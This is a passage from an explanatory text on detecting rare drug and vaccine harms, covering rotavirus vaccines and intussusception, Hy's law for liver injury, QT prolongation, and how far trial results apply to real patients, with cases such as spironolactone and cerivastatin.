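Most estimates fall between 1 and 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants, so a trial as large as REST would be expected to have between a third of an extra case and two extra cases. Four or five infants in each group would have intussusception anyway, so one or two more could not have been detected.

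Some of the estimates are uncertain. The Finnish one is based on five cases in the three weeks after a first dose, and its confidence interval is consistent with no excess. Results also differ between countries. Studies of Rotarix in sub-Saharan Africa found no increase, and in Brazil the increase came only after the second dose. O'Ryan gives an overall relative risk in the week after the first dose of 5.4 for Rotarix and 5.5 for RotaTeq.

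Suppose a vaccine raises the number of intussusception cases from 14 to 20 per 100,000 infants over REST's window, an excess at the upper end of the usual range. A trial would need about 740,000 infants in each group to detect it with 80% power. If the excess were 1 per 100,000, the trial would need more than 20 million in each group. If all six extra cases per 100,000 fell in the week after the first dose, and the investigators counted only that week, about 170,000 per group would have been enough. But Merck had good reason in 2000 not to count only a single week, and that trial would still have been five times the size of REST.

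The first studies after licensing were also too small. Heyse and colleagues wrote in 2008 that early data from two of them, planned for about 44,000 and 90,000 infants, confirmed the "lack of association with intussusception" that REST had shown. But if the vaccine caused 1 extra case per 100,000 infants, there would be only about one extra case in the larger study. A later US study of 1.3 million RotaTeq doses found a relative risk of 9.1 in the week after the first dose (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 38.6), or about 1.1 extra cases per 100,000 infants.

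Live rhesus rotavirus, the type in RotaShield, made intussusception more common in mice, but inactivated virus did not. According to Yen and colleagues, researchers predicted from this that any live rotavirus vaccine could cause the condition, and the results for RotaTeq and Rotarix matched the prediction. The mouse experiments could not show how often it would happen in infants, and the full mechanism is still unclear. But in this case, partial knowledge of the mechanism was a better guide to whether the harm existed than two trials with more than 130,000 infants in total.

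Pooling the trials doesn't change the conclusion much. Lu and colleagues combined 25 trials of five rotavirus vaccines, with 200,594 infants. Within 31 days, there were 11 cases of intussusception among vaccinated infants and 9 among those on placebo, a relative risk of 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 2.64). These results are compatible with the findings after licensing, although Lu and colleagues describe the two as contradictory. The upper end of their interval for the excess is 15 cases per 100,000 infants, more than twice the highest usual estimate. They read "no significant difference" as "no difference", a common mistake that a pooled sample of 200,000 makes more tempting.

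### A vaccine tested in 6,799 infants

Not every developer could run a trial like REST. India licensed Rotavac, made by the Indian company Bharat Biotech, in 2014 after a trial in which 4,532 infants received the vaccine and 2,267 a placebo. Six vaccinated infants and two on placebo had intussusception, a relative risk of 1.5 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.4). None of the eight cases came within a month of a dose. By the rule of three, having no such cases among the vaccinated infants excludes a first-month risk above about 1 in 1,500. A vaccine as harmful as RotaShield would have caused, on average, only about half an extra case in a group that size.

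So the trial could not have distinguished Rotavac from RotaShield. Yen and colleagues, reporting on a 2014 expert workshop, still consider trials of 5,000 to 7,000 infants acceptable for new vaccines that resemble the existing ones, as long as studies after licensing look for intussusception. This seems right to me for India. Rotavirus was then killing about 215,000 children under five worldwide each year, about a fifth of them in India, and a trial ten times the size would have delayed a vaccine that prevented more than half of severe cases in the first year of life.

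The studies after licensing found no significant increase in intussusception. Bhandari, Antony and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, monitored 35 hospitals in three states where infants received about 1.4 million doses during the study. For the first two doses, the relative risk over 21 days was 1.56, but the interval ran from 0 to 5.28. Das, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccine (Rotavac) in Indian infants*, describe a separate study at 22 hospitals that ended with 52 vaccinated cases, short of the 220 its designers had wanted.

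The absence of early cases is more informative than either relative risk. Bhandari and colleagues found no intussusception in the week after a first or second dose, when most of the excess cases from RotaShield, Rotarix and RotaTeq occurred. Infants in the study areas received about 970,000 such doses. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk of 1 in 324,000 doses, or about 1 in 260,000 if the hospitals caught only 80% of cases. Both limits are well below the excess risk in Australia or Mexico. Infants in India get their first dose at about six weeks, earlier than in richer countries, and receive an oral polio vaccine at the same time, which weakens the response to the rotavirus vaccine. Either the earlier age or the weaker response could explain the difference.

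The risk after the third dose is less clear. Both studies estimated that intussusception was about 2.4 times as common 8 to 21 days after that dose, but neither estimate was statistically significant. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, the increase would amount to about one extra case per 100,000 doses.

### Was it right to withdraw RotaShield?

CDC said it dropped RotaShield because intussusception is serious and because officials believed that oral rehydration (fluids with salts and sugar) could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. The July 1999 pause had been easy to justify because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting for better data carried little risk.

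The permanent withdrawal is harder to defend by counting deaths. *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, 2011) reconstructed the choice with data available in late 1999. It assumed that 3 million infants a year would get the vaccine and that it would cause intussusception in 1 in 7,000 of them.

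| Per year in the United States | Keep RotaShield | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from rotavirus | 9.8 | 30 |
| Deaths from intussusception caused by the vaccine | 5.5 | 0 |
| Severe illness, mostly hospital stays | 18,300 | 55,000 |

Keeping the vaccine would have roughly halved the deaths and cut hospital stays by two thirds. At the later risk estimates of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 32,000, the vaccine would have caused between one and four deaths a year instead of five or six. The committee's figures are rough and leave out the protection that vaccinated children give to others, which would favor the vaccine further.

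The best argument for withdrawal is that keeping RotaShield might have frightened parents away from other vaccines. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on committee transcripts and interviews with former CDC officials and advisers, found that concern for public confidence strongly influenced the decision, which came during several unrelated vaccine controversies. By the committee's numbers, withdrawal made sense if it prevented at least 15 deaths a year from other diseases. Measles or whooping cough could easily kill that many if vaccination rates fell, but nobody has shown that keeping RotaShield would have lowered them. Wyeth made the final decision to stop selling the vaccine, and it had to consider lawsuits and profits as well as children's health.

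The death counts also leave out a moral argument. Many people think it is worse for a vaccine that doctors recommended to harm a healthy child than for rotavirus to harm a child whom nobody chose to expose. But it is difficult to see why that should outweigh a halving of deaths when parents could have been told the risk and left to choose.

In poorer countries, RotaShield's benefit would have far outweighed its risk of intussusception. Before rotavirus vaccines came into wide use, the infection killed about 1 child in 293 worldwide, by the estimate O'Ryan cites, or about 3,400 in a million. Rotarix and RotaTeq prevent about half of severe cases in poor countries, and if RotaShield had done as well, it would have saved about 1,700 of those children. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have caused 100 cases of intussusception. Even if all those infants had died for lack of surgery, the vaccine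 would have saved 17 children for each one it killed.

After Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in the United States, other countries were still legally free to use it. Many public health experts wanted to keep studying it in developing countries, but according to Yen and colleagues, some governments were reluctant to test a product that had left the American market. US decision makers had foreseen this reluctance.

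*The Rotavirus Vaccine Landscape, an Update* notes that seven years and "several million deaths" passed after RotaShield was withdrawn before the next vaccines arrived. That figure counts everyone who died of rotavirus, and RotaShield would have saved only some of them. Vaccines reach poor countries slowly, and ten years after RotaTeq and Rotarix came out, only about 80 countries had added them to their national programs. If RotaShield had reached one in ten of the world's infants over those seven years and prevented half of the deaths among them, it would have saved about 140,000 to 210,000 children, depending on whether rotavirus killed 400,000 or 600,000 a year. The true number could be much lower, since Wyeth might have charged too much or produced too little, but it would probably still exceed the number the vaccine would have harmed.

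A narrower recommendation might have kept most of the benefit. Some later analyses found that RotaShield's risk came mainly from first doses at 90 days of age or older, according to *Group A rotavirus gastroenteritis*, although a World Health Organization (WHO) safety committee concluded in 2009 that the data were too limited to be sure. In a later test of RotaShield in Ghana, two doses starting in the first month of life prevented 63% of rotavirus disease in the first year. Nobody could have known about the age pattern in October 1999, but a suspension would have left time to look for it.

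WHO first advised that no infant should start the newer vaccines after 15 weeks of age, because RotaShield had been linked to intussusception. Many children in poor countries are vaccinated late, so the limit excluded them. An analysis estimated that dropping the age limits would prevent about 47,200 more rotavirus deaths among the children born each year and cause about 294 deaths from intussusception. WHO's advisers recommended dropping the limits in 2012, and WHO did so the next year.

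## Predicting a rare harm from a more common warning sign

Merck enrolled about 70,000 infants to check a vaccine for one rare harm, and few companies can run a trial that large. A cheaper approach is to look for a warning sign, a milder and more common event that tends to precede or accompany the severe harm. If one in ten people with the sign dies, a trial that rules out a rate of the sign above 1 in 1,000 also rules out a death rate above 1 in 10,000, provided the same ratio holds for the new drug.

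Regulators use this reasoning for liver injury. According to FDA's guidance for companies, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), liver injury caused more drugs to be withdrawn for safety reasons over a 50-year period than any other single harm. Most of the withdrawn drugs caused death or the need for a liver transplant in 1 patient in 10,000 or fewer, so trials of the usual size would rarely include a case. Animal tests had generally given no clear warning, and nobody could tell in advance which patients were susceptible.

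### Hy's law

Damaged liver cells leak enzymes called ALT and AST into the blood. The liver also clears bilirubin, a yellow waste product of old red blood cells, and when bilirubin builds up the patient develops jaundice. Laboratories compare each measurement with the upper limit of normal, the top of the range for healthy people. Under the guidance, a Hy's law case has three components:

1. The drug damages liver cells. Usually this means that more people on the drug than in the control group have ALT or AST at least three times the upper limit of normal.
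2. At least one of those people also has bilirubin above twice the upper limit, without early signs of blocked bile flow, which would raise a different enzyme.
3. Nothing else explains the combination, such as viral hepatitis, an existing liver disease or another drug.

Jaundice is a serious warning sign because a healthy liver can clear far more bilirubin than it needs to. If bilirubin rises because liver cells are damaged, the drug has disabled so much of the liver that some patients will not recover. High enzymes without jaundice mean that cells are leaking but the liver as a whole still works well enough. Hy's law therefore depends on knowing how livers fail, but it can work even when no one knows how a particular drug harms the liver.

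The law is named after Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist who observed that 10 to 50% of patients with this combination died before liver transplants were available. Senior (2014), in *Evolution of the Food and Drug Administration Approach to Liver Safety Assessment*, recounts that Robert Temple of FDA proposed the name at a 1999 conference. Zimmerman objected to it but agreed with the principle. The numerical cut-offs came from the judgment of experts at a 1978 meeting that such values were "markedly abnormal", not from an analysis of data.

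FDA reviewers look for these cases with a program called eDISH, which plots each participant's highest ALT against their highest bilirubin. Anyone high on both is a candidate, and a doctor then reads the patient's history to decide what caused the injury. In one of Senior's examples, the candidate was taking the comparison drug, warfarin, and had undiagnosed pancreatic cancer. Senior therefore objects to companies that count cases from blood tests alone.

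### The one-in-ten ratio

The FDA estimates that liver injury leading to death or a transplant occurs at about a tenth the rate of Hy's law cases. Two studies support the estimate. Andrade, Lucena and colleagues (2005), in *Drug-induced liver injury*, analyzed 461 cases from a Spanish registry. Among patients with damaged liver cells, 11.7% of those with jaundice died or needed a transplant, compared with 3.8% of those without it. Björnsson and Olsson (2005), in *Outcome and prognostic markers in severe drug-induced liver disease*, reviewed reports that Swedish authorities had received since 1970. The death rate was 12.7% among the 409 patients who had damaged liver cells and bilirubin at least twice the upper limit of normal.

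In the guidance's example, 3,000 people take a drug and nobody has a Hy's law case. The rule of three puts the rate of such cases below 1 in 1,000, and dividing by ten puts the rate of fatal injury below 1 in 10,000. The company would need 30,000 people to show this by counting deaths alone.

Counting Hy's law cases instead of deaths allows a smaller trial, but it relies on an assumed ratio of deaths to cases. The trial cannot check that ratio, which comes from other drugs. The 95% confidence applies only to the first step, the limit on the rate of Hy's law cases. The guidance describes the ratio as both "roughly" a tenth and "at least" a tenth. A minimum ratio is enough to raise an alarm, since a drug with many Hy's law cases must then cause some deaths. But showing that deaths are rare requires a maximum ratio, because a drug that kills four in ten of the people with the sign could kill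 four times as many as the calculation allows.

The ratio varies between drugs. The table combines the Swedish figures with those from *Comprehensive analysis and insights gained from long-term experience* (Stephens, Robles-Diaz and colleagues, 2021), an update from the Spanish registry. The last column recalculates FDA's limit using each drug's own ratio.

| Drug | Patients with the sign | Died or had a transplant | Highest rate of fatal injury after 3,000 people with no case |
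|---|---|---|---|
| Halothane, an anesthetic (Sweden) | 15 | 6 (40%) | 1 in 2,500 |
| Flutamide, for prostate cancer (Spain) | 12 | 4 (33%) | 1 in 3,000 |
| Tuberculosis drugs (Spain) | 16 | 4 (25%) | 1 in 4,000 |
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate, an antibiotic (Spain) | 54 | 3 (5.6%) | 1 in 18,000 |
| Erythromycin, an antibiotic (Sweden) | 32 | 0 | 1 in 11,000, from an upper limit of 9% |

The numbers are small, so some of the variation is chance. Erythromycin's zero deaths among 32 patients are compatible with a ratio close to one in ten, but halothane's six deaths among 15 patients would be very unlikely at that ratio.

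Registries may also make the ratio look too high, since doctors are more likely to report severe cases. Weber, Mircheva and colleagues (2026), in *Aspartate aminotransferase and model for end-stage liver disease reliably predict mortality*, report mortality from all drug-induced liver injury of 1 to 6% in population studies and 9 to 13% in registries. If registries do inflate the ratio, one in ten overstates the danger of most drugs, which is the safer error when setting a limit. FDA's *Premarketing Evaluation of Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2007), an earlier draft, called the ratio a rule of thumb, which seems right.

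### Troglitazone and bromfenac

In 1997 FDA approved two drugs after the warning sign had appeared in their trials. One was troglitazone (Rezulin), the first of a new class of drugs for type 2 diabetes, approved on 29 January. None of the 2,510 people who took it in trials had liver failure, but a group that size would probably include no cases even if the drug caused liver failure in 1 user in 10,000.

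The blood tests were more informative. ALT rose above three times the upper limit in 1.9% of people on troglitazone, against 0.3% on placebo. It rose above 30 times the limit in five people, two of whom had jaundice. Two cases in 2,510 people is 1 in 1,255. If about a tenth of such cases are fatal, that predicts fatal injury in about 1 user in 12,500. With only two cases, the predicted rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 70,000.

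After troglitazone was approved, doctors began reporting liver failure. In a diabetes trial run by the US National Institutes of Health, one of the 585 people given the drug died of liver failure despite a transplant. Between 1997 and 1999, doctors received four letters urging them to test patients' livers monthly, but the letters did little to change what they did. Even monthly testing could not have protected everyone. Among 94 cases of liver failure reported to FDA, 19 patients went from normal tests to irreversible injury in less than a month. Patients died, had a transplant or developed brain impairment from liver failure an average of 24 days after jaundice appeared.

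Troglitazone left the British market in 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until 21 March 2000. By then, patients could take rosiglitazone or pioglitazone, drugs of the same class that caused little or no liver injury. The FDA estimated the rate of severe liver injury from troglitazone at 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10,000. *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction*, a review of drugs that harm the liver, gives a much lower figure of 1 in 40,000.

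In long-term arthritis trials of bromfenac, a painkiller sold as Duract, 2.8% of patients on the drug had levels of the liver enzyme ALT above three times the upper limit of normal, against none on placebo. Two of the 1,195 people exposed also had raised bilirubin, a rate that predicts fatal liver injury in about 1 in 6,000 long-term users. The short trials for pain had shown little sign of harm, so FDA tried to limit the risk by approving bromfenac on 15 July 1997 for no more than ten days' use, and not for arthritis.

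The time limit on bromfenac depended on doctors following it, but they prescribed the drug to arthritis patients for longer. Within six months the FDA had received reports of severe liver failure, including two patients who needed transplants. All the severe cases involved more than ten days of use. A stronger warning on the label and a letter to doctors did not stop the deaths, and because other painkillers worked just as well, bromfenac left the market on 22 June 1998. Later estimates put the rate of liver failure at about 1 in 10,000, close to the rate predicted from the two cases with the warning sign.

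### Drugs that the sign helped to stop

Dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, produced two Hy's law cases among about 1,000 people, and the FDA did not approve it. A study in Portugal, where the drug was already on sale, later found fatal liver injuries. Tasosartan, another blood pressure drug, produced one Hy's law case. The FDA asked for a much larger safety study before approval, and the drug's development ended, so nobody knows whether it would have killed anyone.

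The best-documented example is ximelagatran (Exanta), a pill to prevent blood clots. In short trials after joint replacement, patients on ximelagatran had no more liver abnormalities than those on older treatments. In trials longer than 35 days, the liver enzyme ALT rose above three times the upper limit of normal in 7.6% of the 6,948 patients on ximelagatran, against 1.1% on warfarin. Nearly all the ximelagatran patients with raised ALT improved whether or not they stopped taking the drug, and only 2 of the 18 who restarted it had another rise. Someone looking at enzymes alone could have concluded that patients' livers adapted to the drug.

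The bilirubin results were evidence against that conclusion. Of about 7,000 patients on ximelagatran, 37 had raised ALT and bilirubin together, against 5 of 6,230 in the comparison group. At least 13 of the 37 had no other explanation, a rate of about 1 in 540 patients on the drug. That rate predicts fatal injury in 1 in 5,400, and at least one of the 7,000 patients did die of liver injury. Ximelagatran never reached the US market. Its maker withdrew it in February 2006, when it was on sale or approved in 22 countries, after a patient in a 35-day surgical trial had severe liver injury.

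The comparison group also shows why the third criterion matters. Five of its 6,230 patients, or about 1 in 1,250, had the same abnormal blood tests without taking ximelagatran. At that rate, a trial that gave a harmless drug to 3,000 similar patients would be expected to produce two or three candidate cases, and the result would depend on whether doctors could correctly identify other causes.

### How reliable is the sign?

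A sign is sensitive if it appears with most of the drugs that cause severe injury, and specific if it seldom appears with drugs that do not. Raised liver enzymes are sensitive but not specific. Tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, raises them in as many as half of patients but does not cause severe liver injury. Aspirin, heparin and the cholesterol-lowering statins also raise them with little risk of severe harm. A regulator who rejected every drug that raised liver enzymes would keep all of these off the market.

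Senior explains why specificity matters so much for rare harms. Suppose a test detects every case of an injury that affects 1 person in 1,000, and has a specificity of 95%, so it gives a false alarm for 5% of people without the injury. Among 100,000 people, it would find all 100 cases but also give 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. For more than 90% to be correct, the specificity would have to be 99.99%.

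Hy's law is much more specific for predicting which drugs will cause liver failure than which patients will develop it. Robles-Díaz, Medina-Caliz and colleagues (2016) point out in *Biomarkers in DILI* that most patients who meet its criteria recover fully. But a drug that repeatedly causes liver injury this severe will probably kill some patients if enough people take it. In 2009 the FDA knew of no drug with Hy's law cases that had later proved safe in a larger population.

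The sign's record of no false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. FDA's guidance names four drugs with two or more cases: dilevalol, bromfenac, troglitazone and ximelagatran. With only four drugs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 50%. The sign also now keeps many suspect drugs from reaching a larger population, so nobody finds out which of them would have been safe.

#### Injuries that skip the sign

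A trial with no Hy's law cases offers little assurance against drugs that damage the liver in other ways. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, blocked the flow of bile, which the second criterion excludes, and killed some elderly patients. Fialuridine at first caused only modest liver injury, then over several months destroyed the energy supply of patients' cells until multiple organs failed.

Even with the usual kind of injury, a single test can miss patients who will develop liver failure. *Risk of Acute Liver Failure in Patients With Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2015) examined 15,353 members of a Californian health plan whose doctors had diagnosed drug-induced liver injury, 30 of whom developed acute liver failure. Only 68% of the 30 met the criteria at diagnosis. Trials would probably miss fewer cases, because they test people repeatedly and can catch jaundice that develops later. Only about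 2% of the patients who met the criteria went on to liver failure, far below one in ten, perhaps because ordinary medical records include many milder or misdiagnosed cases.

#### Monitoring that interrupts the injury

Investigators test participants' blood every few weeks and may stop the drug when liver enzymes rise. This protects the participants, but it can also prevent the jaundice that would have revealed the danger. If early stopping prevents half of the Hy's law cases, the upper limit on the rate of fatal injury doubles, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Doctors in ordinary practice test less often, so their patients may not get this protection.

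FDA therefore advises that it may be unnecessary to stop the drug automatically when liver enzymes exceed three times the upper limit of normal, since most people's livers adapt. It suggests considering stopping when enzymes exceed eight times the limit, stay above five times for more than two weeks, or exceed three times along with raised bilirubin, slow clotting or symptoms such as nausea. This is an uncomfortable compromise, because a trial can only tell a drug like tacrine from one like troglitazone if some participants keep taking it after their enzymes rise.

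#### Patients who already have liver disease

The criteria assume that people start with roughly normal blood tests. *Emerging Tools to Support DILI Assessment in Clinical Trials* (Amirzadegan, Tesfaldet and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 92 people with severe chronic liver disease. Before treatment began, 28% of the placebo group and 37% of the drug group had ALT and bilirubin above the cut-offs. FDA staff are trying out charts that show how each patient moves from their starting category, but according to Amirzadegan and colleagues, nobody has established a death rate for the sign in any chronic liver disease.

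For other patients, the method has a good record. Amirzadegan and colleagues write that no drug has left the market because of this kind of liver injury since 2000, around when companies began to adopt eDISH widely. Better laboratory screening may explain part of this record, and withdrawals are a crude measure of harm. For example, FDA approved the antibiotic telithromycin in 2004 and, after reports of liver failure, removed two of its three approved uses in 2007 but kept it on the market.

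### The QT interval

Heart specialists use a different warning sign, a long QT interval, for torsades de pointes, a rapid, irregular heartbeat that can kill within minutes. The QT interval is the time on a heart trace from the start of the signal that makes the ventricles contract until they have recharged, usually about 400 milliseconds. Many drugs lengthen it by blocking hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart muscle cells as they recharge. If recharging takes too long, a cell can fire again too early and set off the arrhythmia.

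Terfenadine, a hay fever pill sold in the United States from 1985, lengthened the QT interval by only about 6 milliseconds on average. The liver normally converts almost all of the drug into another compound, fexofenadine. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks that conversion, and in people who took both drugs, terfenadine built up and lengthened the interval by about 80 milliseconds. Some patients who took such combinations died. Terfenadine left the US market in 1998, after its maker had introduced fexofenadine, which relieves hay fever without this effect.

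Since 2005 ICH has asked companies to measure how most new drugs affect the QT interval. Healthy volunteers typically take the drug at ordinary and high doses, a placebo, and moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that reliably lengthens the interval. The drug passes if the confidence interval rules out an average lengthening of 10 milliseconds. Fewer than 100 volunteers are often enough, because a drug that affects the QT interval usually does so in nearly everyone. Hy's law cases, by contrast, are themselves rare, so looking for them still takes thousands of people.

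There is no fixed ratio between the milliseconds a drug adds to the QT interval and the deaths it causes. Moxifloxacin exceeds the threshold, but doctors still prescribe it because it very rarely causes torsades. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, lengthens the interval considerably but also seldom causes torsades, probably because it blocks other channels as well. A QT study can therefore identify a drug that needs more investigation, but unlike Hy's law, it cannot give an upper limit on deaths.

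Using the QT interval as a warning sign also keeps some useful drugs from patients. FDA approved ranolazine for angina, chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, in 2006, but only for patients whom other drugs had failed, partly because it lengthened the interval. A trial of about 6,500 patients then found almost the same death rate with ranolazine as with placebo, and FDA widened the approval in 2008. Many other compounds never reach a human trial because companies drop them after laboratory tests for hERG blocking, and nobody can count how many would have been safe. That loss is easy to accept for another hay fever pill, but much harder for a disease with no good treatment. Since 2022, ICH has let companies support a finding of low risk by combining laboratory results with heart traces from early trials, which may save some of these compounds.

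## Checking whether trial results apply to the people who will take the drug

A trial's upper limit on a harm rate holds for people like its participants, on the same dose and under the same supervision. Once regulators approve a drug, doctors often prescribe it to people who are older than the participants, have other illnesses and take other drugs. External validity is how far a trial's result holds for those people. Developers of AI models also face the question of whether test results hold when users' requests differ from the test inputs.

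### How participants differ from users

Some eligibility rules protect people who are more likely to come to harm, such as pregnant women or patients with failing kidneys. Others make the drug's effect easier to see by excluding people who may soon die of something else or who take drugs that affect the same outcome. Van Spall, Toren and colleagues (2007), in *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Controlled Trials Published in High-Impact General Medical Journals*, reviewed 283 trials and found that 81% excluded people with some common medical condition and 54% excluded people on commonly prescribed drugs. About 39% excluded older adults, and about 39% excluded some women for reasons such as pregnancy or breastfeeding. Van Spall and colleagues considered fewer than half of the exclusions strongly justified.

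People who qualify for a trial must also volunteer, and those who do get closer supervision than most patients. Staff test their blood on a schedule, check that they take the drug correctly and stop it if problems appear. Many patients also stay on a drug far longer than any trial participant did.

To measure how many real patients would have qualified for a trial, researchers turn each eligibility rule into something they can look up in medical records, such as an age, a diagnosis or a blood result. They then count the patients with the disease who meet every rule. *Research protocol for an observational health data analysis* describes such a study for newly diagnosed metastatic prostate cancer, in which hospitals, registries and insurers keep their own records and share only the results.

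*Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of exclusion rates, covering 305 trials. The median trial would have excluded 77% of patients with the disease, and a quarter of the trials would have excluded 89% or more. *Bridging evidence worlds*, a 2026 review, reports that often about one third of patients would qualify, and that the main obstacles are age, other illnesses, severity and earlier treatment.

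Studies that estimate how many patients would qualify for a trial probably overstate the number, because researchers cannot exclude patients under a rule they cannot check. *Target trial emulation in oncology* (2026) reviewed studies that tried to reproduce cancer trials from patient data. Researchers could apply a median of 62% of a trial's eligibility rules when they used registries or linked databases, but only 20% when they relied on insurance claims and hospital records alone.

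A patient who would not have qualified for a trial may still respond to the drug exactly as the participants did. For example, some trials exclude people who live too far from the clinic. If few of the patients who will take the drug would have qualified, that is a reason to ask which groups were excluded and whether the drug could affect them differently.

### The arithmetic of a small or missing group

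A median of 1,787 people take a standard medicine before EU approval. If none of them has a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 600. If 5% of them, or 89 people, have kidney disease, the limit for patients with kidney disease is 3/89, or 3.4%, because only those 89 people provide direct evidence about them. A harm that affected one kidney patient in 50 would have about a 17% chance of not appearing among the 89.

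If the trials exclude the group, they provide no direct evidence about it. Suppose a drug harms 1 in 10,000 of the kind of people studied and 1 in 500 of an excluded group that makes up a fifth of users. The rate among all users is

0.8 × 1/10,000 + 0.2 × 1/500 = 0.00048

or about 1 in 2,100, nearly five times the rate among the people studied. Among a million users, 480 would suffer the harm, and 400 of them would come from the excluded fifth. The trials would have only a 16% chance of producing a case. If the same 1,787 participants had included the vulnerable group in proportion to its share of users, the chance would have been 58%.

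If investigators know which group is vulnerable, they could do better still by studying it separately, since observing 1,500 of its members would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

### Spironolactone after RALES

Spironolactone can raise potassium in the blood because it blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and excrete potassium. Too much potassium (hyperkalemia) can stop the heart. The risk is greater for patients who also take ACE inhibitors, standard heart failure drugs that raise potassium too. Doctors understood this danger before the drug's main heart failure trial, the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES).

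*The Effect of Spironolactone on Morbidity and Mortality in Patients with Severe Heart Failure* (Pitt, Zannad and colleagues, 1999) reported that over an average of two years, 35% of the 822 patients on spironolactone died, against 46% of the 841 on placebo. The investigators excluded anyone with potassium above 5.0 millimoles per liter, or with creatinine (a waste product the kidneys clear) above 2.5 milligrams per deciliter. They tested patients' blood every four weeks for the first twelve weeks and regularly after that.

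Severe hyperkalemia occurred in 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 fewer cases per 1,000 patients on spironolactone to 17 more, so the trial did not rule out a substantial increase, even in these selected and closely monitored patients.

Prescribing of spironolactone rose quickly after the trial. *Rates of Hyperkalemia after Publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues, 2004) linked prescriptions to hospital admissions for 1.3 million people aged 66 or older in Ontario, Canada. The study followed patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure.

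| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths in hospital linked to hyperkalemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that Ontario had 560 more admissions and 73 more deaths in 2001 than expected from earlier trends. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, but this is weak evidence that the benefit had disappeared. If spironolactone worked as well as it had in RALES, 115 extra users per 1,000 patients would have prevented about 13 deaths per 1,000 over two years. A fall that small is hard to detect among elderly patients who often die within a year or two of leaving hospital.

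Several differences between participants and users could explain the extra admissions. RALES patients averaged 65 years old and 27% were women, compared with 78 years and 50% in a group of ordinary patients, according to *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission*. A US study cited in *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* found that prescriptions rose sevenfold after RALES and that 31% of the patients had potassium or creatinine above the trial's limits. Poor kidney function matters a great deal for this harm. Among patients with chronic kidney disease, *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* reports 54.8 admissions for hyperkalemia per 1,000 person-years with spironolactone and 18.6 without it. Patients on spironolactone did not die less often.

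The Ontario study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the rise in hyperkalemia. For example, beta-blockers, which can also raise potassium, came into wider use for heart failure in the same years. Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, found that prescriptions also rose sharply in Tayside, Scotland, but admissions for hyperkalemia did not. They thought careful blood testing was a likely reason.

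If that is right, RALES measured the safety of spironolactone in carefully selected patients who had regular blood tests. Doctors in Tayside seem to have selected and tested their patients well enough, while many in Ontario prescribed the drug without doing so. The instructions for using a drug safely should include the trial's exclusions and testing schedule, and a regulator who approves a drug based on such a trial has to ask whether ordinary clinics can follow them.

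### Cerivastatin

Bayer sold the statin cerivastatin, under the name Baycol, from 1997. All statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a rapid breakdown of muscle that releases proteins into the blood and can destroy the kidneys. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001 after reports of deaths. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* cites analyses in which the rate of reported deaths was 16 to 86 times as high as with other statins. Of 31 people whose deaths doctors had reported, 12 were also taking gemfibrozil, a cholesterol drug from another class, the fibrates.

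Graham, Staffa and colleagues (2004), in *Incidence of Hospitalized Rhabdomyolysis in Patients Treated With Lipid-Lowering Drugs*, measured this risk using the records of about 252,000 patients from US health plans. The last column of the table shows the rule of three applied to their figures.

| Treatment | Cases per 10,000 person-years | Person-years needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
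| Atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin alone | 0.44 | 68,000 |
| Cerivastatin alone | 5.3 | 5,600 |
| Cerivastatin with a fibrate | 1,035 | 29 |

By this estimate, about one in ten patients who took cerivastatin with a fibrate for a year was hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis. The estimate is rough because the study found only 24 cases in total, but even the lower end of its confidence interval is 389 per 10,000, or 1 in 26. So a harm that was rare among all users was common in a group that trials of a cholesterol drug normally exclude, because a second cholesterol drug would blur the result. A study in which 30 to 80 people took both drugs for a year would probably have revealed it, but researchers could not ethically run that study once they suspected the harm.

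Studying how the body clears cerivastatin would have been a safer way to discover its interaction with gemfibrozil. According to *Dietary Modulation of CYP3A4 and Its Impact on Statins and Antidiabetic Drugs*, the body eliminates cerivastatin only by breaking it down, mainly with two liver enzymes called CYP2C8 and CYP3A4. Having two routes gives some protection when something blocks one of them, but gemfibrozil strongly inhibits CYP2C8, which takes part in both. In *Gemfibrozil greatly increases plasma concentrations of cerivastatin* (2002), Backman, Kyrklund and colleagues gave both drugs to ten healthy volunteers and found that gemfibrozil raised their total exposure to cerivastatin more than fivefold. They published this after the drug's withdrawal, but a similar experiment before approval could have revealed the interaction without relying on cases of muscle breakdown.

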